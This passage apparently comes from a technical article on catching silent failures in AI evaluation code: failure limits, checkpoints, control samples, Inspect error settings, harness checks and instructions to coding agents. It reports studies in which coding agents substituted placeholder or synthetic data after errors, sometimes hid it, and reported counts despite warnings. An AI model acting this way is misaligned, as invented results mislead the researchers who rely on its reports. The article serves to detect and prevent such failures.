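        key = sample["id"]
        if key not in scores and key not in failures:
            try:
                scores[key] = is_harmful(sample["request"], sample["reply"])
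            except (NoReply, JudgeFailure) as error:
                failures[key] = repr(error)
            checkpoint.write_text(json.dumps([scores, failures]))
        if len(failures) > limit:
            raise RuntimeError(f"{len(failures)} samples failed, see {checkpoint}")
    total = len(scores) + len(failures)
    if total != 500:
        raise RuntimeError(f"expected 500 samples, found {total}")
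    return scores, failures
```

The handler catches two exception types, both of which mean that the judge returned no verdict. A misspelt variable or a missing `import json` raises a different exception, which stops the run at the first sample. Most programming mistakes affect every sample, so strict failure usually wastes only seconds of running time, unlike in the 30-hour example.

If a scoring function raises an exception, LatticeFlow AI's evaluation product marks that sample as failed instead of giving it a zero, and lists failed samples separately in the results.

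### Checkpoints, counts and failure rates

`score_condition` writes a checkpoint, a saved copy of the work so far, after every sample. If the machine fails in hour 29, the team restarts the script and it continues from the last checkpoint. The script doesn't retry samples that have already failed, because retrying them would favour verdicts that parse. If the team fixes the judge, for instance by raising its output limit, it should delete the checkpoints and score all the replies again in both conditions, so that the same version of the judge scores every reply.

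The final check compares the number of outcomes with the 500 samples in the experiment's plan. Comparing it with `len(samples)` would miss an incomplete input file, because a file with only 480 requests would yield 480 outcomes and the counts would match. The check also catches duplicate identifiers, since the script skips the second sample with the same identifier and the total falls below 500.

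The limit on failures applies to each condition separately. In the running example, the two conditions together had 160 failures in 1,000, or 16%, so the comparison would have passed a 20% limit on the combined rate even though the fine-tuned model's failure rate was 30%. The results table should list each condition's failure rate and number of retries beside its metric, even when both failure rates are under the limit.

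### Setting the failure limit

A sensible limit depends on the size of the effect that the team is looking for. Because worst-case bounds on a difference are as wide as the two failure rates added together, failures can shift the difference by at most that amount. Chance can shift it too. If e is the effect sought and h is half the width of the 95% confidence interval for the difference, then chance and failures together won't wipe out the effect as long as each condition's failure rate satisfies

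f ≤ (e − h) / 2

With 500 samples per condition and a harmful share of about 20%, h is 1.96 × √(2 × 0.2 × 0.8 / 500), or about 5 points. To detect a change of 10 points, the team can accept failure rates of up to 2.5%, or 12 samples per condition. The baseline run, with 10 failures, would pass. The fine-tuned model's run would stop at the 13th failure, which would come after about 43 samples if the failures were spread evenly.

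If the team is looking for a 5-point change, the formula allows no failures, and the experiment needs more samples. With 5,000 samples per condition, h falls to about 1.6 points, and the team could look for a 3-point change and accept 35 failures in each condition.

This limit may be stricter than necessary. It is based on the worst case, in which the missing replies are as misleading as possible, and that is unlikely if the failure records show only dropped connections. A team could reasonably allow more failures of that kind, as long as it decides to before seeing the scores. Otherwise, it may be tempted to relax the limit only when it likes the result.

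### Control samples with a known score

The rules so far detect a fault only if it raises an exception or leaves a sample missing. Many of the faults described earlier do neither. For example, a dictionary lookup can return `False` because the judge has renamed the field. A control sample, which is a reply whose correct score the team already knows, can reveal these faults. It goes through the same code as the other replies but doesn't count toward the metric.

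Both harmless and harmful controls are necessary. If the code turns every failure into `False`, only a harmful control will expose the fault, because a harmless one will be labeled correctly even when the judge fails. The controls should also resemble the real replies. In the running example, the judge failed mainly on long replies, so a one-line control would probably have passed. If the judge fails on 30% of long replies, ten long harmful controls have a 97% chance of revealing the fault (1 − 0.7¹⁰), while three have a 66% chance.

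The team can test the whole pipeline by replacing the model with a function that always returns the same saved reply. The final figure should be 100% if that reply is clearly harmful and 0% if it is a refusal. The test only needs to call the judge, and it covers the loading, parsing and averaging code, but it doesn't measure how well the judge handles borderline cases.

If the controls run first, a broken scorer stops the run before the team has spent much money. Repeating them at the end can show whether something changed during the run, such as the judge version the provider serves.

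### Error settings in Inspect

Inspect offers many of these rules as settings. UK AISI's current documentation describes most of those in the table, and UK AISI's *inspect eval-retry* describes `--continue-on-fail`:

| Setting | Effect |
|---|---|
| `fail_on_error=True` (default) | The run stops at the first sample with an error |
| `fail_on_error=12` | The run fails if more than 12 samples have errors |
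| `fail_on_error=0.1` | The run fails if more than 10% of samples have errors |
| `fail_on_error=False` | Errors in samples never make the run fail |
| `--continue-on-fail` | Past the limit, the run completes the other samples before it possibly fails |
| `retry_on_error=3` | Inspect tries a failed sample up to three more times before counting it |
| `score_on_error=True` | Inspect scores whatever a failed sample had produced |
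| `fail_on_refusal` | A reply that a content filter stopped becomes an error |

The value 12 matches the limit calculated above. The 10% tolerance is UK AISI's example, suggested for development or an unreliable service. With that tolerance, the worst-case bounds on a comparison of two conditions could be as much as 20 points wide.

Samples with errors normally receive no score, so the metric leaves them out, and Inspect prints a warning that some samples failed. With `score_on_error`, they count toward the metric. In UK AISI's four-sample example, accuracy would fall from 1/2 to 1/3 if the error occurred while the agent was working and the scorer marked its unfinished attempt as wrong. Counting these samples is appropriate if an agent's crash is part of what the benchmark measures. However, with `--no-fail-on-error` also set, the run always ends with the status "success", no matter how many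 samples failed.

A scorer that can't obtain a verdict returns an unscored result. Inspect stores it as NaN, leaves it out of the metric and keeps the reason, such as `grader_failed`. UK AISI's *Custom Scorers* recommends raising an exception only when the scoring code fails to run or receives invalid input.

An unscored result is not an error, so it apparently doesn't count towards `fail_on_error`. In the running example, Inspect's built-in judge would have returned 150 unscored results for the fine-tuned model, and the run would have finished successfully even under the strictest setting. To notice the missing scores, the team would have to check the `scored_samples` and `unscored_samples` counts that Inspect stores with each metric, which would be 350 and 150.

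Even these counts can miss failures. Inspect can run each sample several times, called epochs, and average the scores. According to UK AISI, if one of two epochs is correct and the other is unscored, the sample counts as scored, with a score of 1.0. Half the verdicts could therefore be missing while `unscored_samples` is zero. A custom scorer that returns `None` doesn't add to `unscored_samples` either.

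Inspect can also recover after its own process dies, for example when the machine runs out of memory. It keeps completed samples in a database on disk for three days and can combine them with the unfinished log. Samples that were in progress normally run again, but a user can record them as errors instead, which is useful if the same few samples hang every time. The `--incomplete-max` option limits how many samples the user can record as errors this way. For example, UK AISI says a run should not count as completed if a provider outage interrupted most of its samples.

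### Testing the checks by breaking the system

Checks are code, so they can fail silently too. Wu's personal-assistant system, which runs about 40 scheduled jobs, provides several examples. In each of its 22 incidents over eight weeks in 2026, something had failed while all the automatic indicators showed normal operation. At the end of the study, the system had 4,286 unit tests and 827 other checks.

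One summary function counted only checks with the status "fail". A check that raised an exception had the status "error", so the function didn't count it and reported that all the rules held. It would have been safer to count the checks that passed and compare that number with the number expected, as `score_condition` does with samples.

In another case, the program that ran the checks read their code from one field of a configuration file, but 67 checks had their code in a field with a different name. For months, the program executed an empty string in place of each of these checks. An empty string is valid Python and raises no exception, so all 67 passed.

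A third fault resembles the missing `import json`. An automatic tool inserted a new validation step into eight scripts but did not add the import that step needed. Each script raised a `NameError`, a handler caught it, and the script skipped the validation while its tests passed.

Wu discovered the empty checks through a practice called sabotage validation. Before relying on a new check, someone introduces the fault it should detect, confirms that the check fails, and undoes the change. One new check did not fail, and investigating it led to the other 66. The practice also exposed checks that searched the source code for a particular string and found it in their own definitions.

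A team can do the same with an experiment. It might delete 20 requests from the input file, rename the judge's output field, or make the judge return unfinished JSON. The last of these is easy to automate with pytest, a common testing tool for Python. Here `scoring` is the file that contains the two functions above, and `samples` is a list of 500 samples:

```python
def test_failure_limit(monkeypatch, tmp_path):
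    monkeypatch.setattr(scoring, "ask_judge", lambda request, reply: '{"harmful": tr')
    with pytest.raises(RuntimeError, match="13 samples failed"):
        scoring.score_condition(samples, tmp_path / "check.json", limit=12)
```

The first line of the test replaces the judge with a function that always returns a broken verdict. The test passes only if `score_condition` then raises an exception with the expected message. Without the `match` argument, the test would also accept the `RuntimeError` about a wrong number of samples, so it could pass even if the failure limit didn't work.

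People found about 70% of Wu's silent failures by reading the system's output and noticing, for example, that a daily digest looked shallow. Unit tests found almost none, partly because Wu selected only silent failures, and a fault that a test had caught would never have become one. The operator may also have been unusually attentive. Still, the finding supports reading a few dozen replies and verdicts before believing a percentage, which is how the researchers with the CORRECT and INCORRECT parser noticed their error.

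Wu also assessed how well checks would have worked against 15 of the 22 incidents. The checks in place beforehand would have fully prevented none of them (0%) and given partial warning of two. The checks added afterwards would at least partly block 13 from recurring (87%). The study includes only incidents that got past the existing checks, so the 0% is weak evidence against those checks. The 87% is an assessment of the new checks by the people who wrote them. The figures suggest that a team should add a check for every fault it discovers but shouldn't expect its checks to catch a new kind of fault.

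All of this comes from one system, which wrote messages to a user, so the percentages may not carry over to experiments. Wu and the AI model Claude classified the incidents without independent reviewers, and Claude also drafted the paper. Wu says readers can trace the numbers to a public repository.

### Withholding a value instead of attaching a warning

Sometimes a service returns a wrong answer but reports success, so no exception occurs for a script to catch. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi, 2026) reports a test of 15 public research databases with plausible but mistaken queries. Ten ignored at least one misnamed filter and returned the count for the unfiltered query, which was up to 691 times too large.

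Dip and colleagues built a check into the harness, the program that carries out an agent's requests. The check sends two extra queries and tests whether the counts add up. For example, if a catalogue has 120 human samples, 30 of them from the liver, then the counts of liver samples (30) and non-liver samples (90) should add up to the count of all human samples (120). If the service ignores the liver condition, it returns 120 for all three queries, and the check fails because 120 + 120 does not equal 120.

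The researchers then compared different ways of using this evidence. Seven open models answered counting questions about a catalogue of 400 records while the service had one of six faults:

| What the harness did | Wrong answers | Range across models |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 74.0% | 32–87% |
| Warned the agent | 70.1% | 19–87% |
| Warned it, with a prompt allowing "cannot be determined" | 18.2% | 0–59% |
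| Withheld the value and accepted only checked counts | 1.7% | 0–3.7% |

A warning by itself hardly helped, as the agents evidently noticed it but reported the number anyway. In tests with an earlier version of the check, their stated confidence fell from 1.00 on fault-free runs to 0.43 after a warning, and they mentioned the warning in 40% of their wrong answers. A scoring function that logs a warning and returns 0 can easily lead a person to make the same mistake.

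Permission to give no answer made a large but unreliable difference. Among three newer models given a warning and permission, GPT-5.6 Sol gave wrong answers 2.3% of the time, GPT-5.6 Terra 35.9%, and GPT-5.6 Luna 45.1%. Only enforcement by the harness, the program surrounding the model, was reliable across models. When it withheld the value, none of the three gave wrong answers more than 1.4% of the time.

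Withholding the value lowered the open models' share of correct answers on the faulty service from 16.4% to 2.4%, and they nearly always replied that the count was unknown. On a working service, the check did not change their accuracy. This tradeoff is acceptable in an experiment because an unknown value is recorded as a failure.

Clear errors did help agents find the right answer in another test. Dip and colleagues gave the open models documentation for nine real databases in which one filter name was slightly wrong. Without any check, 3.5% of answers were correct. When the harness rejected requests with an undocumented parameter, 70.8% were correct, presumably because the rejection made the agents look for the right name.

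The study also tested a modern relative of failure-oblivious computing. In this version, the harness replaced a suspicious count with one that it had calculated by another route. On six new kinds of fault, with no model involved, the results for 216 counting tasks were:

| | Wrong | Correct | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 132 | 84 | 0 |
| Replace a suspicious count | 102 | 79 | 35 |
| Withhold a suspicious count | 53 | 41 | 122 |

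Replacing the count gave more correct answers than withholding it, but also nearly twice as many wrong ones, and the harness had marked 49 of the wrong replacements as verified. Withholding gave 53 wrong answers, all from faults that satisfied the check, for example because the service applied the same wrong rule to every query, so the 1.7% holds only for faults that the check can detect. The researchers ran these faults on services they had built themselves, and they can't release the logs for the three GPT-5.6 models.

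### Auditing a finished run

If a team keeps an experiment's code and logs, a reviewer can still find a swallowed failure after the experiment is over. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites an audit by Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah in which a language model judged whether projects by automated research systems contained a methodological flaw. The model was right 53.7% of the time when it had only the paper, which is close to guessing, and 81.5% of the time when it also had the logs and code.

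Luo and others studied different flaws, such as leaking test data into training and reporting only the best of several results, so the gain for swallowed exceptions could be larger or smaller. A broad handler is easy to see in the code but usually not in the paper, and the code alone doesn't show how often it ran. In MLR-Bench, judges with the code and logs found more placeholder data than human reviewers did.

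If the team has saved the judge's replies and the failure records, an auditor can count the failures, read the reason for each, and recalculate the metric without them. If the handler in `is_harmful` returns `False` and logs nothing, the auditor can see that failures might have occurred but would have to rerun the judge to estimate how many.

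## Instructions to coding agents about error handling

Linter rules and failure limits deal with bad error handling after an agent has written it. A team can also try to prevent it with instructions in the system prompt or in a project file that the agent reads before it starts. OpenAI and Anthropic both publish examples.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic recommend

OpenAI's *Model guidance* recommends a system prompt for the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. One rule in the prompt forbids silent defaults and "broad try/catch blocks or success-shaped fallbacks", and requires the model to pass errors on or make them visible.

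The `except Exception` in the original `is_harmful` is a broad try/catch block, and the `False` in `.get("harmful", False)` is a silent default. OpenAI doesn't define a success-shaped fallback, but the natural reading is a substitute that has the same form as a real result:

```python
def label(request, reply):
    try:
        return {"status": "ok", "harmful": is_harmful(request, reply)}
    except NoReply:
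        return {"status": "ok", "harmful": "weapon" in reply}
```

Here `is_harmful` is the strict version, which lets the `NoReply` exception propagate when the judge doesn't answer. The handler catches only that exception, so it isn't broad. But it labels the reply with a keyword search and sets the status to "ok", so later code can't tell whether the label came from the keyword search or the judge.

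The prompt also forbids returning early on invalid input without logging or notification. On its own, this rule would be too weak for a scoring function, because code that logs a warning and returns `False` would comply.

Other parts of the prompt may work against the rule on errors. They require the model to persist until it has finished the task and to make reasonable assumptions if details are missing. The missing detail might be the colour of a button in a web application, but a column of data in an experiment. The prompt allows the model to end with "an explicit blocker" and a question, but an agent that can generate synthetic data may not treat missing data as a blocker.

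Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* includes a sample instruction against over-engineering, which it says Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 tend to do. Under this instruction, the model should not add error handling, fallbacks or validation "for scenarios that can't happen", and should validate only at system boundaries such as user input and external APIs. Anthropic advises developers to retest any technique described for a specific model before using it with another.

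This instruction should reduce clutter, but it wouldn't prevent the most harmful handlers in an experiment. The judge is an external API that often fails, so even the original `is_harmful` arguably complies with the instruction. An agent might also take the instruction as a reason to leave out `assert len(scores) == 500`, since the file should contain 500 scores.

Programmers can write more specific rules for their own agents. One is to let errors reach the calling function instead of catching them and logging a warning. Another is to assume that required data exist, so the agent writes `verdict["harmful"]`, which stops the program if the field is missing, and reads settings as `config.temperature` instead of through `getattr` with a default. This second rule should still allow checks that stop the run, because those protect the experiment.

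Codex takes such rules from files named `AGENTS.md` and inserts them into the conversation before the user's request. It reads the files from the project's top folder down to the one where the agent is working, and files in deeper folders override those above them. A team can therefore keep strict rules in its experiments folder without affecting its website code, as long as it starts the agent in the experiments folder. OpenAI says it trained the model to follow these files closely.

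### Asking the agent to review its own code

A coding agent that breaks a rule while writing code may still find the mistake when it rereads the code. A programmer can therefore ask it to review the code for places where a failure produces a placeholder value, and to make the code raise a descriptive error instead.

A model that reads the whole script in a second pass could find problems that a linter can't, because it may work out that `False` means "harmless". It could check narrow handlers and dictionary defaults the same way.

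Anthropic recommends asking Claude to check its work against stated criteria and claims this reliably catches errors, especially in code and mathematics. It makes an exception for Claude Opus 5, which already checks its work well, so asking it to do so mainly adds time and cost.

A second pass also uses more computing, and the extra computing alone could improve the code. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026) compared techniques for improving code on four models, allowing each technique the same number of model calls. In one technique, self-refinement, a model criticises and rewrites its own code. Generating several versions and keeping the one ranked highest by an automatic method did at least as well as self-refinement in 13 or more of 16 comparisons, on measures not used in the ranking. These measures covered complexity, security and assessments by two judge models, but not swallowed exceptions.

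Kadam also tested quality instructions without any extra calls. The number of maintainability problems that a code analyser reported went up on every model.

### Code quality over several rounds

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) found a clearer benefit from instructions. The benchmark has 36 programming problems, each divided into three to eight checkpoints. At each checkpoint, the agent receives a new specification and extends the program it wrote earlier. It doesn't see the tests or its previous conversation.

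The researchers measured two kinds of decline. Verbosity is the share of lines that duplicate other code or match one of 137 wasteful patterns. Erosion measures how much of a program's complexity sits in a few complicated functions. It starts from a function's cyclomatic complexity, which is roughly one plus the number of places where the code can branch:

mass of a function = complexity × √(lines of code)

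erosion = (mass of functions with complexity above 10) / (mass of all functions)

Suppose a program has one function with 36 lines and a complexity of 12, and three functions with 9 lines and a complexity of 4 each. The masses are 72, 12, 12 and 12, so erosion is 72/108, or 67%. Erosion averaged 68% for agents in the benchmark and 34% for 473 human-maintained Python projects.

The baseline prompt asked for little more than a program that met the specification. Two other prompts gave advice on quality, and both included "extra defensive checks or try/catch blocks that are abnormal" in a list of things to minimise. One of them, called anti-slop, consisted mostly of such advice. These are its results for three OpenAI models, with the baseline first:

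| Model | Erosion | Verbosity | Checkpoints passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.3 Codex | 0.64 → 0.42 | 0.46 → 0.31 | 11.2% → 11.2% |
| GPT 5.4 | 0.51 → 0.28 | 0.33 → 0.24 | 10.7% → 9.2% |
| GPT 5.5 | 0.49 → 0.21 | 0.32 → 0.21 | 14.8% → 9.2% |

The other prompt, which required the agent to plan before writing, produced smaller improvements. Both prompts lowered the starting levels of erosion and verbosity, but the code generally kept getting worse at about the same rate. One exception was GPT 5.4, whose code improved between the first and last checkpoints under the anti-slop prompt.

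Agents received the prompt again at every checkpoint, so the decline can't be due to their losing track of a first-round instruction in a long conversation. Because the rate of decline is unchanged, code that starts cleaner also tends to stay cleaner. Only the starting level matters if an agent writes a scoring script once and never revises it.

The two prompts improved the code but raised the cost per checkpoint by 12.1% on average. With the anti-slop prompt, GPT 5.5 passed 18 of the 196 checkpoints, down from 29, though that drop could be due to chance (z ≈ 1.7 if the checkpoints are treated as independent).

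None of this shows that the line about try/catch blocks had any effect. The anti-slop prompt also contained warnings against "god functions", which do too much, and heavy nesting, and either warning could have reduced erosion. Orlanski and colleagues did not report handlers separately. The wrong code can even score better on their complexity measure, because the original `is_harmful` has a complexity of 2 and the strict version has 4.

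### Requests that agents ignored

The evidence on logging, a related habit, is less encouraging. *Do AI Coding Agents Log Like Humans?* (Ouatiti, Sayagh and colleagues, 2026) examined 4,550 pull requests (proposed code changes) that agents had submitted to 81 open-source projects, and reports that agents failed to comply with 67% of constructive logging requests.

That percentage apparently comes from only 15 pull requests whose task descriptions contained a logging instruction. The agents complied in five. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval for the failure rate runs from 38% to 88%. Detailed wording didn't help, since agents met three of the 11 specific requests and two of the four vague ones.

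Another 36 pull requests came from projects with an instruction file that asked for logging. Agents complied in three, but they may not have seen the file in the other cases.

Most of these requests were to add something, while a rule against broad handlers is a prohibition. The closest comparison is an instruction to remove debugging output before submitting the code. All ten pull requests under that instruction complied, but they came from one project, and the agents may never have written any debugging output, so the study is weak evidence of how well agents obey a prohibition. Ouatiti and colleagues recommend enforcing logging standards with linters and other automatic checks.

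### Fewer handlers, more disclosure or permission to stop

An instruction about error handling can be meant to reduce the number of harmful handlers, make the agent disclose what it has substituted, or give the agent permission to stop and report a failure. The evidence is better for disclosure and permission to stop than for reducing handlers.

Neither SlopCodeBench nor the logging study measured harmful handlers. In MLR-Bench, Claude Code used placeholder data after errors despite an explicit instruction not to fabricate results. If training rewards code that keeps running, as the popular explanation holds, an instruction has to counteract repeatedly reinforced behaviour.

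Newer models may need fewer rules. Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) reports that the company removed over 80% of Claude Code's system prompt for models such as Claude Opus 5 and Fable 5, with no measurable loss on its coding evaluations. But code that swallows exceptions can pass an evaluation that never triggers one, so this doesn't show that these models handle errors well. The post doesn't mention whether the removed text included rules on error handling.

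Whether agents disclose synthetic data seems easier to influence than whether they generate it. When SciIntegrity-Bench removed the pressure to finish from its prompt, agents hid synthetic data much less often but generated it almost as often. This comparison didn't test an explicit request for disclosure, which might work better or worse.

Anthropic's published sample instruction for agents that handle financial records requires Claude to say plainly if it skipped a required check. According to the blogger desty, the company's guide to Claude Fable 5 also recommends that the model compare each claim in its report with a tool result from the session and identify anything unverified.

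Instructions can give an agent permission to stop. In the study by Dip and colleagues, allowing agents to answer "cannot be determined" made a large but unreliable difference, though the agents were answering counting questions rather than writing experiments. For coding tasks, Anthropic suggests asking Claude to report an infeasible task or an incorrect test instead of working around it.

### An instruction for experiment code

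The form of an instruction may matter as well as its aim. Anthropic recommends describing the desired behaviour instead of the forbidden one, and explaining the reason for a rule because Claude can generalise from the explanation. Willison notes that lists of prohibitions can make the latest models' results worse. Anthropic also found that its own system prompt, project files and user requests sometimes contradicted each other, so Claude needed more reasoning to decide what to do.

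The following instruction covers all three aims. It is untested.

```
# Error handling in experiment code

This code produces measurements. We can work with a missing
result, but an invented one may mislead us.

When writing experiment code, coding agents should let errors stop the run. The only exception is a failure that affects a single sample, which they should catch by its specific type, recording the sample's ID and the error separately from the scores. They should read required fields and settings directly, so that a missing one raises an error. The code should also check that the number of samples matches the plan, and stop if it does not.

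If a coding agent used different data, a different model or a different method from the one requested, it should say so in the first sentence of its report and beside every number affected. It should also give the number of failed samples for each condition.

Stopping
- If something the experiment needs is missing or broken and you
  cannot repair it, stop. A report of what failed and what you tried
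  counts as a completed task.
- This takes priority over any instruction to keep going or to make
  reasonable assumptions.
```

The reporting rule specifies where to put the disclosure because agents in SciIntegrity-Bench often left it out of their tables. The last line addresses the conflict with system prompts like OpenAI's, but it may not always work, since a model may give its system prompt more weight than a project file.

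An agent working overnight, with nobody to answer its questions, especially needs permission to stop without a result and report the failure. A script that starts the next stage should treat that report as a failed run.

Anthropic cautions that its instruction for financial records guides Claude but doesn't enforce anything, and recommends that a person approve each call to a tool that can move money. The error-handling instruction has the same limitation, so a team that adopts it still needs the linter, the failure limit and the control samples.

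Researchers could test the instruction by including or omitting each of its three parts, which gives eight versions. Under each version, agents would run the same experiments with deliberate faults, such as an empty data file or a judge that returns unfinished JSON. The researchers would count how many failures the scripts record as scores, how many substitutions go undisclosed in the reports, and how often the agents stop. Some experiments should contain no faults, because permission to stop might also lead agents to abandon work they could have finished.
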